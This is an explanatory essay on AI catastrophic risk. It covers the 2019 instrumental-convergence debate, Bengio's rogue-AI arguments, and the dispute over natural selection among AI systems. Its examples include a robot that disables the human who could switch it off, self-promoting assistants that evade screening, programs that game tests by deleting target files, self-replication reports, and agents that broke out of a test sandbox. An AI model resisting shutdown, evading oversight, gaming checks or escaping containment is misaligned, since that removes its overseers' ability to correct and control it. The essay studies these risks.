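# Competitive equilibrium or one harmful system: which matters more for AI risk

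## The dispute and its terms

Arguments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe tend to start from one of two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments compete and produce many AI systems, some kinds spread while others disappear, and the mix eventually reaches an equilibrium that determines whether people are safe. In the second, one person, company or system does so much damage alone that the good behaviour of all the others hardly matters. People who start from the first scenario ask about incentives and stability, while those who start from the second ask how many people could build the dangerous system and who could stop them.

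Both pictures turned up, thoroughly mixed, in an argument that several prominent AI researchers had in public in 2019.

### The coffee robot

On 26 September 2019, Anthony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published a short opinion article in Scientific American, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people confuse intelligence, which is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them, with the drive to dominate. Intelligence and that drive go together in human minds because human ancestors were primates, among whom clever animals rose in the group and left more offspring. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun did list other dangers, and they thought it almost certain that people would turn AI into weapons.

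LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and the long thread that followed survives as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, illustrated it with a toy Markov decision process, a simplified world that lists the situations an agent can be in, its possible actions, the odds of each result and the rewards. The robot in his example is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell argued that the best policy for fetching coffee includes pressing the button.

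Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and *p* is the chance that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. The robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore better for any *p* above zero, even if nobody gave the robot hatred or ambition. Russell had used the same example against LeCun in a Vanity Fair piece by Maureen Dowd, which Fortune (2017) recommended.

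Zador questioned whether switching off the human is optimal. He argued that killing people is risky unless the robot is omnipotent, because people retaliate. They might also build "protector robots", at least as well armed as the coffee robots, solely to stop other robots from killing humans. An omnipotent robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable shield around its off switch. LeCun added that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would leave safeguards out of the objective.

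These objections can be added to Russell's calculation, though nobody in the thread did so. Let *r* be the chance that retaliation or a protector robot stops the attacker before it delivers the coffee, and let *c* be a penalty for harming a person that the designers have written into the objective. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − *r* − *c*, and the robot does better by pressing only if *r* + *c* is smaller than *p*. Russell had set *r* and *c* to zero. He answered Zador by asking whether 2 + 2 stops being 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He was right within his model, but Zador was also right that the model leaves out most of the world. On the shield, Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid.

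So the disagreement was over the sizes of these quantities, which the thread barely discusses. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout and later worked on a formal theory of power-seeking, argued that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given a realistic environment and some beliefs about the system's objective. He also pointed out an error in the article's subtitle. Evolution produces a survival instinct, but it does not follow that there will be none without evolution.

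Some participants disagreed over *c*. Richard Mallah said that the necessary caveats are too many to write into an objective one by one, and that businesses have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. LeCun answered that designers can correct objectives as they go, and cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks once the bad effects showed. Russell took the same case as proof of his own point, since a company full of capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. The correction had worked in that case, but the mistake had left Facebook time to make it.

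LeCun's boldest claim was about *r*. He wrote that a second machine built solely to neutralise a harmful superintelligent one "will win every time", given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared such defenders to a police force that deals only with AI systems. The claim can be tested, but it assumes that somebody has built the defender before the attack, given it comparable computing power and made sure that it behaves as intended. Yoshua Bengio, who was in effect moderating, read one of Russell's remarks as a worry about the last condition, since an armed protector robot can also have a faulty objective.

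Zador's and LeCun's defences both rely on the population picture, in which other machines and people surround the harmful machine and their reactions make attack a losing strategy. LeCun expressed this view when he described the whole matter as one of law, economics and controlling "complex dynamical systems composed of many agents in interaction". Russell's example, by contrast, involves only one robot and one human, with no police.

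### Bengio's question

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the method behind most current AI. He suggested in the thread that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of faulty objectives, while Russell was not content to run such a risk. He then asked a question the others had hardly touched. Even if ways exist to keep AI systems under control, how can anyone guarantee that no single person will unleash a dangerous one, out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power? He added that the AI need not even be superintelligent for this to be a concern.

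Bengio was asking about the worst case among everyone with access, so it doesn't answer him to argue that most designers will be sensible or that most robots will find attack unprofitable. LeCun's closest reply was that for millennia societies have shaped people's behaviour through upbringing and law, and the behaviour of corporations and governments through law. He granted that this occasionally fails with corporations and governments, and called those failures a more immediate existential threat than AI. He also wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", which may be reassuring about accidents but not about a person who sets out to design such a threat. In his last comment in the thread, Bengio said occasional failure worried him more than it used to because mistakes did only limited, local harm while people were weak, whereas powerful tools increase the harm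 and leave less time to respond.

On a film panel reported by AIPT, LeCun called the premise of *Ex Machina* preposterous. In the film, one man develops a conscious machine, and LeCun said a problem of that size is "not going to be solved by one person". He is probably right about invention, but a person who wants to do harm with AI doesn't need to invent it if others already have and the method is available.

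In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio (2023) defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. He argued that machines of human-level intelligence are possible because brains are biological machines. A computer that could learn as well as a person would overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool what its copies had learned and read at enormous speed. Engineers also already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so someone could build a superintelligent system that acts on its own. Bengio concluded that such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals reliably included human well-being.

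Bengio said this shows only that such a system could exist. His argument that one will exist depends on what people would do. Once a recipe is known and generally accessible, he wrote, it is enough that "one or a few genocidal humans" follow it. Murderous individuals have been limited in the damage they do because they are few and lack the means. A public recipe supplies the means, even if their number stays the same. He argued that nuclear weapons are different because they take huge capital and expertise to make, and each bomb destroys only one city or region.

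The weak place in the argument is the defence. By the time one angry person can run a superhuman system, many other people will presumably be running them as well, and a threat to humanity as it stood in 2023 may be much less of a threat to a humanity with AI help. A month later Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, gave this its own place. He asked experts to put probabilities on four statements, all on the assumption that society and its regulations do not change in relevant ways:

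- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone on Earth will intentionally set such a system a catastrophic goal.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even if A and then B or C happen, existing defences will protect people.

The risk is then roughly

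P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The bracket in the middle is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. With invented values of 50% for each of A, B and C, and a 90% chance that defences hold, the result is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.1, or a little under 4%. If the defences have only a 50% chance of holding, it is almost 19%. Raising B from 50% to 100% with the stronger defences in place only increases the result to 5%. Two readers who disagree about whether a villain will turn up may differ less over the total than two who disagree about LeCun's second machine.

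Bengio accepted that many varied, safe AI systems would help against a rogue one, but he would not rely on them alone. He worried most that a sudden improvement in method would put one system so far ahead of the rest that no defender would have comparable power.

LeCun said in 2019 that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, the debate was about the sex of angels. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation between LeCun and Manyika, he still judged that current systems fall well short of animals and humans in planning and in understanding the physical world, though he had no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. The worry about a single person does not depend on machines reaching that level. Bengio pointed out in the FAQ that a system can be dangerous if the things it is good at, such as language, are enough to do great harm.

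### Three questions in one dispute

The people in the thread were answering at least three different questions. The first is whether competition among AI systems and their makers ever reaches a stable state. The second is whether people do well in that state. The third, Bengio's, is whether one actor can upset that state or act before competition reaches it.

The question about settling needs two terms. *Selection* is the process by which variants that are copied or kept more often become more common. It does not require a desire to survive. If customers keep the more capable of two AI systems and drop the other, selection has taken place. This somewhat weakens the argument of the *Terminator* article, which treated natural selection as a part of animals' past that AI had skipped. In his 2023 essay, Bengio described selection among AI systems as already under way: many people make small changes,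 the more powerful versions win, and others copy how they were made. He expected this to favour more autonomous systems, and cited Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will favour selfish ones. The importance of selection is still disputed. In May 2026, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* remarked on how little attention evolution by natural selection receives in the debate about catastrophic risk.

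An *equilibrium* is a state in which no participant can gain by changing course alone. Suppose two companies both skip a long safety test. If either ran the test while its rival did not, it would lose months and customers, so neither does, although both might prefer that both tested. This is an equilibrium, but a poor one for the public. Much optimism about AI moves too quickly from the claim that competing parties will reach an equilibrium to the claim that the outcome will be good. The forum essay *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* holds that parties with different goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, holds that evolution favours mutualism. Both works make both claims, and each claim needs its own evidence.

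A *single actor* is one person, organisation or AI system whose action alone could cause the harm, by malice, error or misalignment. Such an actor could still cause the harm in a good equilibrium. Nobody gains by leaving an equilibrium, which deters those who care about gaining, but someone who wants to destroy, or who has misjudged what his machine will do, may leave anyway. Timing also matters, because Zador's protector robots would help only against an attack that comes after they are built, and Bengio's sudden jump in capability could come first.

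### Who the one individual is

Discussions of the exception often concern a harmful system programmed by one individual. That individual could be any of at least three sorts of people, and distinguishing them requires two more terms. *Misuse* is harm done by a system that does what a malicious or reckless person wants. A *misaligned system* pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

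The malicious builder is the clearest case of misuse. Bengio's example was Chaos-GPT, which somebody instructed, as a joke, to destroy humanity. It wasn't competent enough to make any progress. The careless builder wants something ordinary, such as profit or a lead over a rival, and risks other people's lives to get it. Bengio illustrated the willingness to take such risks with the Trinity test of 1945, when the makers of the first atomic bomb went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Carelessness can lead to misuse, if a reckless person gets exactly the dangerous thing he asked for, or to misalignment, if he releases a system whose aims he never checked.

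Harm from a well-meaning builder is the hardest to foresee. Bengio imagined someone asking a very capable AI to fix climate change. The instructions do not define harm clearly enough, so the system identifies people as the main obstacle and designs a virus that kills much of the human population, which nobody wanted. LeCun's remark that only a stupid designer would omit the safeguards applies best to the careless builder, because a malicious builder omits them on purpose and the well-meaning builder included every safeguard he thought of.

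"Programmed" is also too narrow a word, because the individual in question may never have written code. Bengio noted in 2023 that people could already give a system its goals in ordinary language, and that Auto-GPT, a program built around ChatGPT, had shown how easily a system that only answers questions becomes one that pursues goals.

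## When natural selection acts on AI systems

Biologists use the term "natural selection" more broadly than Zador and LeCun did. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, and a population that meets all three evolves by natural selection, whether it consists of finches, languages or computer programs:

- Variation: the members of the population differ in their traits.
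- Heredity: later members tend to resemble the earlier ones they come from.
- Differential reproduction: members with some traits leave more successors than members with others.

AI systems meet these conditions easily. Many models are on sale at once, they differ, and customers adopt some more than others. Heredity doesn't require a system to copy itself. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, pointed out that a model trained from scratch still inherits the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked for its predecessors. Some theorists would relax the conditions further. The simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) are meant as a proof of concept for selection among things that never reproduce. But meeting the conditions doesn't determine which traits will spread.

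### The arithmetic of copying

George Price published an equation in 1970 that tracks the spread of any measurable trait:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here *z* is the amount of the trait a system has and z̄ is the population average, so the left side is the change in that average from one round of copying to the next. Fitness, *w*, is the number of copies a system leaves in the next round, and w̄ is the average fitness. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the trait makes no difference. The other term accounts for imperfect inheritance. In it, Δz is the average difference in the trait between a system's copies and the system, and E is the average over all systems.

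Lewontin's conditions correspond to parts of the equation. The covariance is zero without variation or differences in reproduction, and without heredity the inheritance term exactly cancels the covariance term. In each case the average does not change.

Suppose that one AI assistant in a thousand has a habit of steering its users towards installing more copies of it. Give these assistants *z* = 1 and all others *z* = 0, so that z̄ is simply the share *p* of self-promoting assistants. If an ordinary assistant leaves one copy per round, a self-promoting one leaves 1.1, and the copies are exact, the equation becomes

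Δp = 0.1 × p × (1 − p) / (1 + 0.1 × p).

The ratio of self-promoting to ordinary assistants starts at 1 to 999 and grows by 10% each round. In the first round, the self-promoting share rises by about a hundredth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice. When the share is near half, it rises by more than two points a round. Self-promoting assistants make up half the population by round 73 and all but one in a thousand by round 145. Reaching half takes 73 years if a round is a yearly product release, or three days if a round is an hour.

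If the company screens its assistants and deletes a share *d* of the self-promoting copies each round, each self-promoting assistant leaves 1.1 × (1 − *d*) copies, which is less than one when *d* is more than one in eleven. If the screen catches one in five, each leaves 0.88 copies, and the habit falls from half the population back to one in a thousand in about 54 rounds. The company could also retrain the self-promoting copies instead of deleting them. Retraining works through the inheritance term, and the threshold is again one in eleven while the habit is rare.

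A mediocre screen is therefore enough, as long as it catches every self-promoting variant equally often. Suppose one assistant in a million promotes itself but passes the screen. It leaves 1.1 copies a round, 25% more than the 0.88 left by self-promoting assistants the screen can detect, and its variant makes up half the population after 145 rounds. If the company tightens the screen until it deletes half of the detectable ones, the hidden variant leaves twice as many copies as they do. It still grows by 10% a round relative to honest assistants, so the tighter screen doesn't make it spread faster, but the self-promoting assistants that remain are ones the screen can't detect. The hidden variant will die out, however, if its disguise reduces its copies by more than one in eleven.

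Most of the argument about AI and evolution is about whether harmful systems leave more copies than harmless ones, who deletes the harmful ones, and how often one is missed.

### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks, whose paper Bengio cited in 2023, begins his argument with competition. In his scenario, companies and armies hand tasks to AI agents because the agents are cheaper and more efficient than staff. Overseers check the work carefully at first, then less as months pass without a correction. Organisations that insist on checking fall behind those that have stopped. The tasks become larger and vaguer, and eventually agents hold bank accounts, control other AI systems, and hire and fire people.

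Buyers create variation by adapting agents to their own purposes and giving them different side-constraints, which are rules limiting how an agent may pursue its goal. For example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. Hendrycks argues that the agent with the looser rule will generally do better, because it can do everything the law-abiding agent can and can also break the law when that helps. Loose constraints then spread because companies copy what succeeds.

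Hendrycks argues that natural selection would make AI systems selfish, meaning that they would act in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others. Nobody has to intend this, not even the system itself. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males father more cubs themselves, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last. Cooperation can also evolve, chiefly through kinship and the return of favours, but Hendrycks expects these mechanisms to fail between people and machines that no longer depend on people. In his scenario, selfish agents then persuade their overseers to give up still more control, agents begin to design the next agents, and the time between generations shrinks from years to minutes.

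He concludes that making some AI systems safe is not enough, because other developers will build less altruistic agents that outcompete the altruistic ones. The example of the self-promoting assistant shows how this could happen. At the start, 999 in every 1,000 assistants were harmless, but the self-promoting ones still displaced them.

The conclusion requires a positive covariance, though, and Hendrycks supports that with a plausible story but no measurement. An agent that breaks the law exposes its owner to fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Hendrycks partly concedes this when he describes agents that risk getting caught only if the fines do not exceed the profits. Suppose the losses outweigh the profits, and a selfish agent leaves 10% fewer copies than an ordinary one. If careless developers turn one ordinary copy in a thousand into a selfish one every round, the share of selfish agents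 settles at one in a hundred. Safe systems then keep the market, contrary to Hendrycks's prediction. One in a hundred may still be far too many if a single system can do enormous damage, but that is Bengio's worry about the rare harmful system, and it doesn't depend on selection favouring selfishness.

Hendrycks uses web browsers as one example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer lost to Chrome despite Microsoft's monopoly, because users disliked a slow and unreliable program. Selection by users mostly led to better browsers. But users also reward things that are bad for them. In his other commercial example, TikTok's competitors copied its addictive short clips because people watched them. So it seems that selection by customers can favor either better or more harmful products, depending on whether customers notice the harm and mind it.

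### Domestication

*The Selfish Machine?* (Philosophical Studies, 2025), by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, is the most detailed reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But they object that the conditions are minimal, and that Hendrycks treats meeting them as if it implied everything people associate with evolution in the wild.

In 2009, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed placing evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully members replicate, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in a trait, and how much success depends on a member's own characteristics rather than luck. Animals that evolve in small inherited steps are clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses are marginal cases. They reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutation or recombination, so they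 don't improve by themselves.

Boudry and Friederich place AI towards the marginal end of cases of natural selection. It is unclear whether most variation in AI would come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers. Developers also borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes lineages and makes selection between them less effective. Engineers can replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension, because engineers have some understanding of what a change will do before they make it, while mutations occur regardless of their effects.

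They compare this directed process with domestication. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry judged whether an animal is domesticated by whether humans control its reproduction. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and they usually don't breed dogs that attack people. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. By analogy, companies that drop an AI model for being aggressive or disobedient make the covariance between those traits and copying negative. Competition, however ruthless, can produce docile systems if it favors docility.

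This process is still natural selection, even if we call it domestication. *The causes of COVID-19*, an article on evolution and public health, quotes the philosopher Robert Brandon's remark that artificial selection is just one type of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich would agree under the minimal definition, but their argument depends on the narrower claim that the human selectors want safe traits, recognise them and stay in charge.

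The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people will stay in charge. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that self-improving AI systems may later direct the process. Such evolution would still be guided by foresight, and so only marginally Darwinian, but people would no longer be guiding it. Boudry and Friederich also accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's warning, that superintelligent systems would gravely endanger human societies if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

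### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Its abstract, as reprinted by the Living Library, defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes *breeder selection*, in which people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, from *ecosystem selection*, in which systems spread by their own success in an open environment without anyone choosing them. This distinction is close to Boudry and Friederich's contrast between domestic and feral AI, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are much less confident that AI will stay domestic.

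Part of their evidence comes from digital evolution. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray wrote Tierra, a program in which small self-copying programs share a stretch of computer memory. Slight copying errors supply mutations, and the programs compete for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts that shorter programs that copied themselves faster came first. Parasites followed, which needed other programs to reproduce, and then hyper-parasites and forms of immunity. Some programs also came to cooperate, and Ray had specified none of these developments. Avida, which *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* describes as the most widely used software in the field, also has self-copying programs that vary and compete for memory and processing time.

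These experiments show that ecosystem selection works in software and readily produces exploitation. Their relevance to AI products is less direct, because Tierra's programs could copy themselves without doing work for anyone, while a commercial model stays in use by doing useful work. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala (2026) combined self-copying with problem-solving and found that the tasks in the environment changed how programs copied themselves, while spontaneous copying changed how they evolved solutions. If this carries over to larger systems, replication would still influence how programs evolve in environments that include useful work.

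Breeder selection has also gone wrong. *The artificial life lesson* describes several results from GenProg, a system that repairs software by breeding variants and keeping the ones that pass a set of tests. When researchers tested whether a sorting program's output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list. In another experiment, the test compared the output with a target file, and a GenProg variant deleted the file, after which every program got a perfect score. People completely controlled which programs reproduced in these cases, but they selected for high test scores, which programs could get without doing the intended task.

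Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think breeding will become harder as AI improves. Farmers selected cows for milk and plants for seed size, traits that don't help an organism escape from the farmer. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that accompanied the paper, contrasts this with AI, where developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that allows people to control other species. In Price's terms, if evasiveness tends to accompany ability, and more capable systems are copied more, the covariance between evasiveness and copying is positive even if nobody selects for evasiveness.

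Boudry (2026) responded with the example of chess computers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which Quillette published in May. Programmers have selected chess computers for ability over decades, and the machines now far surpass the best human players but are no harder to control. This is good evidence against the idea that any increase in ability brings a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence against the biologists' argument, because a chess program can only move pieces on a board, and its operator isn't part of the game. An agent that developers select for success at general office work, however, has to model people, including those who assess it.

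Boudry also challenged one of the paper's examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model modify one of them, and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard such methods as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replied that an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its score on SWE-bench and Polyglot, two sets of coding problems that people chose. He is right about the criteria, so the machine is still a breeding programme, although software does more of the breeder's work.

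### Why imperfect control selects for escape

The comparison of AI developers to breeders fits open-weight models less well, because anyone can download and alter their parameters. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that with so many users, hobbyists and competitors copying and modifying models, the process resembles an ecosystem more than controlled breeding. A company may select for docility, but a platform that adopts its model may select for engagement, and an attacker will select for offensive capability.

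Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without a plan, produced the medieval crops and the dog breeds, and their different tastes led them to select for different traits. He would expect the same variety to make convergence on one selfish type of AI less likely. If criminals breed AI for attacks, the harm comes from the criminals' purposes, just as the harm of cigarettes comes from companies that designed them to be addictive. This point about causes is sound and matters for deciding whom to regulate, but attributing the danger to misuse instead of selection does not reduce it.

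The two sides largely agree about what would happen if control over reproduction were partial. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape. The standard example is an antibiotic that kills most of the bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, much as the imperfect screen left only the assistants it could not detect. Boudry accepts this mechanism. He also thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose, and that eradicating them completely would then be very hard.

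They disagree about how bad this would be. The biologists point out that harm does not require intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates its mammalian hosts. They also argue that self-replicating AI and humanity use common resources, so an efficient replicator will eventually divert some that people cannot live without. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. In a footnote, he mentions that human hunters drove several species of large animals to extinction, but he considers this a special case because it set a uniquely intelligent species against large, dumb animals. He adds that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. His optimism therefore depends on the defenders keeping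 up, which is the same argument LeCun made in 2019 and is separate from the question of selection.

Evolving AI systems could pass on improvements they acquired while running and design their own changes without waiting for lucky mutations. Boudry and Friederich argue that this directedness makes the process less Darwinian, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that it makes the process faster and more alarming. Both descriptions can be true of the same system, and whether to worry depends on whose aims direct the changes.

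### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his objections into a commentary for PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which appeared with a response from the biologists. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought they had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) began with the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They then made three more specific arguments.

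They argued that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", meaning outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. They also argued that deceptive systems gain leverage over people and could use it to acquire the ability to copy themselves with inherited variations, and they cited studies of AI systems that had already copied themselves. The argument about rare failures is the strongest, because a system that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks has a 99% chance of showing no such failure in a test of 1,000 tasks.

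Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that dog breeders also worked from phenotypes for millennia, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a company that misjudges a model may have millions of copies of it running at once, whereas a breeder who misjudges a puppy has one bad dog. Boudry had the stronger argument on precaution. He pointed out that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. His example was the resistance to nuclear power, because the fossil fuels burned in its place killed tens of thousands of people. Even so, he endorsed a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

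Boudry's main argument was that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives. A moth with deceptive markings has no intention to deceive either, but its genes spread if the deception works, so something has a stake in the outcome. Boudry's argument is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, which argued that deception lowers an AI system's fitness because laboratories retrain models that show it. If so, a model that deceives without being caught avoids retraining. His claim may hold for an individual running copy, which usually ends with its task, but successor models inherit a great deal from the models whose behaviour passed inspection.

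Boudry relied on the engineer Eric Drexler for the idea that AI lacks the kind of history that produces survival instincts. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2025) argued that biological selection acts on whole organisms, which must keep themselves alive long enough to reproduce. The chain of DNA copies has been unbroken for billions of years, so every ability animals have evolved in the service of survival. In machine learning, selection acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors in predicting text or following instructions, and Drexler wrote in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that the system's own persistence is not part of that objective. An AI product today may also be a loose collection of dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop, which leaves no lasting individual for selection to preserve.

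Drexler's account explains why a survival drive shouldn't be the default assumption, and it offers a mechanism for LeCun's old intuition. But selection on parameters can still favour motives. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* starts from the premise that training reinforces whatever patterns of thought lead to highly rated behaviour, and that quite different motives could produce the same ratings. For example, a model that wants to help and a model that wants high scores may behave identically in training. Training on long tasks could also reward an agent for staying in operation, because an agent that stops halfway doesn't finish. Whole systems also face selection by people, since companies decide which finished models to keep, imitate and build on.

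### Which kind of selection operates now

The evidence to October 2026 indicates that nearly all selection on AI systems is breeder selection. Companies choose which models to train further and which to withdraw, customers choose among the products, and people who alter open-weight models choose what to pass on. Ecosystem selection would require AI systems that make their own copies in the open, with inherited differences that affect how many copies survive.

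Measurements of self-replication bear on the first part of that requirement. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported on RepliBench, its tests for the component skills. The leading models of the time could do many of the separate steps but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own, and they had particular trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running. Those models are now several generations old. Müller and colleagues cite two preprints that report complete self-copying. Pan and colleagues reported in March 2025 that AI systems had replicated with no human intervention, and Air and colleagues reported in May 2026 that language models had copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. Müller and colleagues say that this ability would allow a transition to ecosystem selection, but that it is not yet a product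 of evolution.

A system that can copy itself once can't necessarily sustain a population. Suppose each escaped copy makes two attempts to install another before somebody shuts it down, and each attempt has a 30% chance of working. Each copy then leaves 0.6 successors on average, and a thousand copies would dwindle to fewer than one after 14 rounds. If the chance per attempt doubled to 60%, each copy would leave 1.2 successors and the population would grow. Variation could therefore rescue a population that is dying out, because one variant might install itself more reliably. A system that only makes exact copies can't produce such a variant, so it belongs with the computer viruses that Boudry and Friederich class as marginal.

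In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) listed five properties to look for in a deployed system: it can create new instances of itself, its memories or tools or code persist in those instances, it has ways of varying them, something selects among the variants, and it has access to an outside environment such as a browser or cloud computers. Several of these are already common, since agents often use browsers and keep memories, and markets and benchmarks constantly select among them. Rana and Singh also cite a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. The combination would become dangerous if it formed a closed loop, in which changes to an agent's memory or code alter how many copies it makes, and the copies keep the changes. Neither Boudry nor the biologists produced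 a case of such a loop running outside human control.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader who commented on Boudry's July essay thought the attack had already erased the line between domestic and feral. But ecosystem selection requires more than escape, and there is no sign that variants of the agents competed and reproduced over successive generations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in August 2026 and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The attack therefore looks less like the parasites of Tierra than like GenProg's deletion of the target file, though carried out by far more capable software against a real company.

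## What makes an outcome stable, and whether people do well in it

The self-promoting assistants in the copying example left 1.1 copies a round no matter how common they were. More often, a behaviour's success depends on what everyone else is doing. Cheating, for example, works well among partners who trust each other but badly among partners who check. Game theory handles such cases by giving each behaviour, or strategy, a payoff that depends on the strategies it meets. In evolutionary game theory, strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies.

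### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

Write E(S, T) for the payoff to someone who uses strategy S and meets someone who uses T. A population in which everyone uses S is at a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, if

E(S, S) ≥ E(T, S) for every alternative T.

Even if everyone plays strategy S and nobody can gain by switching alone, another strategy T may do exactly as well against S as S does. The population can then drift away from S.

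An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that, once common, a small number of users of another strategy cannot displace. Formally, for every other strategy T, either

E(S, S) > E(T, S),

or E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

While newcomers are rare, almost everyone they meet uses S, so whether they spread depends on how well they do against S compared with how well S does against itself. If the two payoffs are equal, the rare meetings with newcomers decide the outcome, and S is stable only if it does better against newcomers than they do against each other.

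According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Richard Lewontin was the first to apply game theory explicitly to evolution, in 1961, and John Maynard Smith introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972. Maynard Smith credited the idea to George Price, who also devised the equation for the spread of a trait, and described him as "better at having ideas than at publishing them".

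An older example is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. In a herd with one bull for every ten cows, the average bull has ten times as many calves as the average cow. Cows that bear sons therefore have more grandchildren, and the share of bulls rises until the numbers are equal. The original herd would have produced more calves per head, but that doesn't cause selection to preserve it. Farmers do keep such herds, by slaughtering most of the bull calves. Breeder selection can hold a population far from its evolutionary equilibrium, but it starts moving back as soon as the breeder stops.

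These definitions identify states where a population would stay, without showing whether it ever gets there. For that, Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the replicator equation in 1978:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff and f̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average and declines if it earns less. The equation assumes a very large population in which anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else and copies always use the original's strategy.

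### Stable and bad for everyone

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. Suppose AI agents trade in pairs, and each can deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each earns 3. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both cheat, each earns 1.

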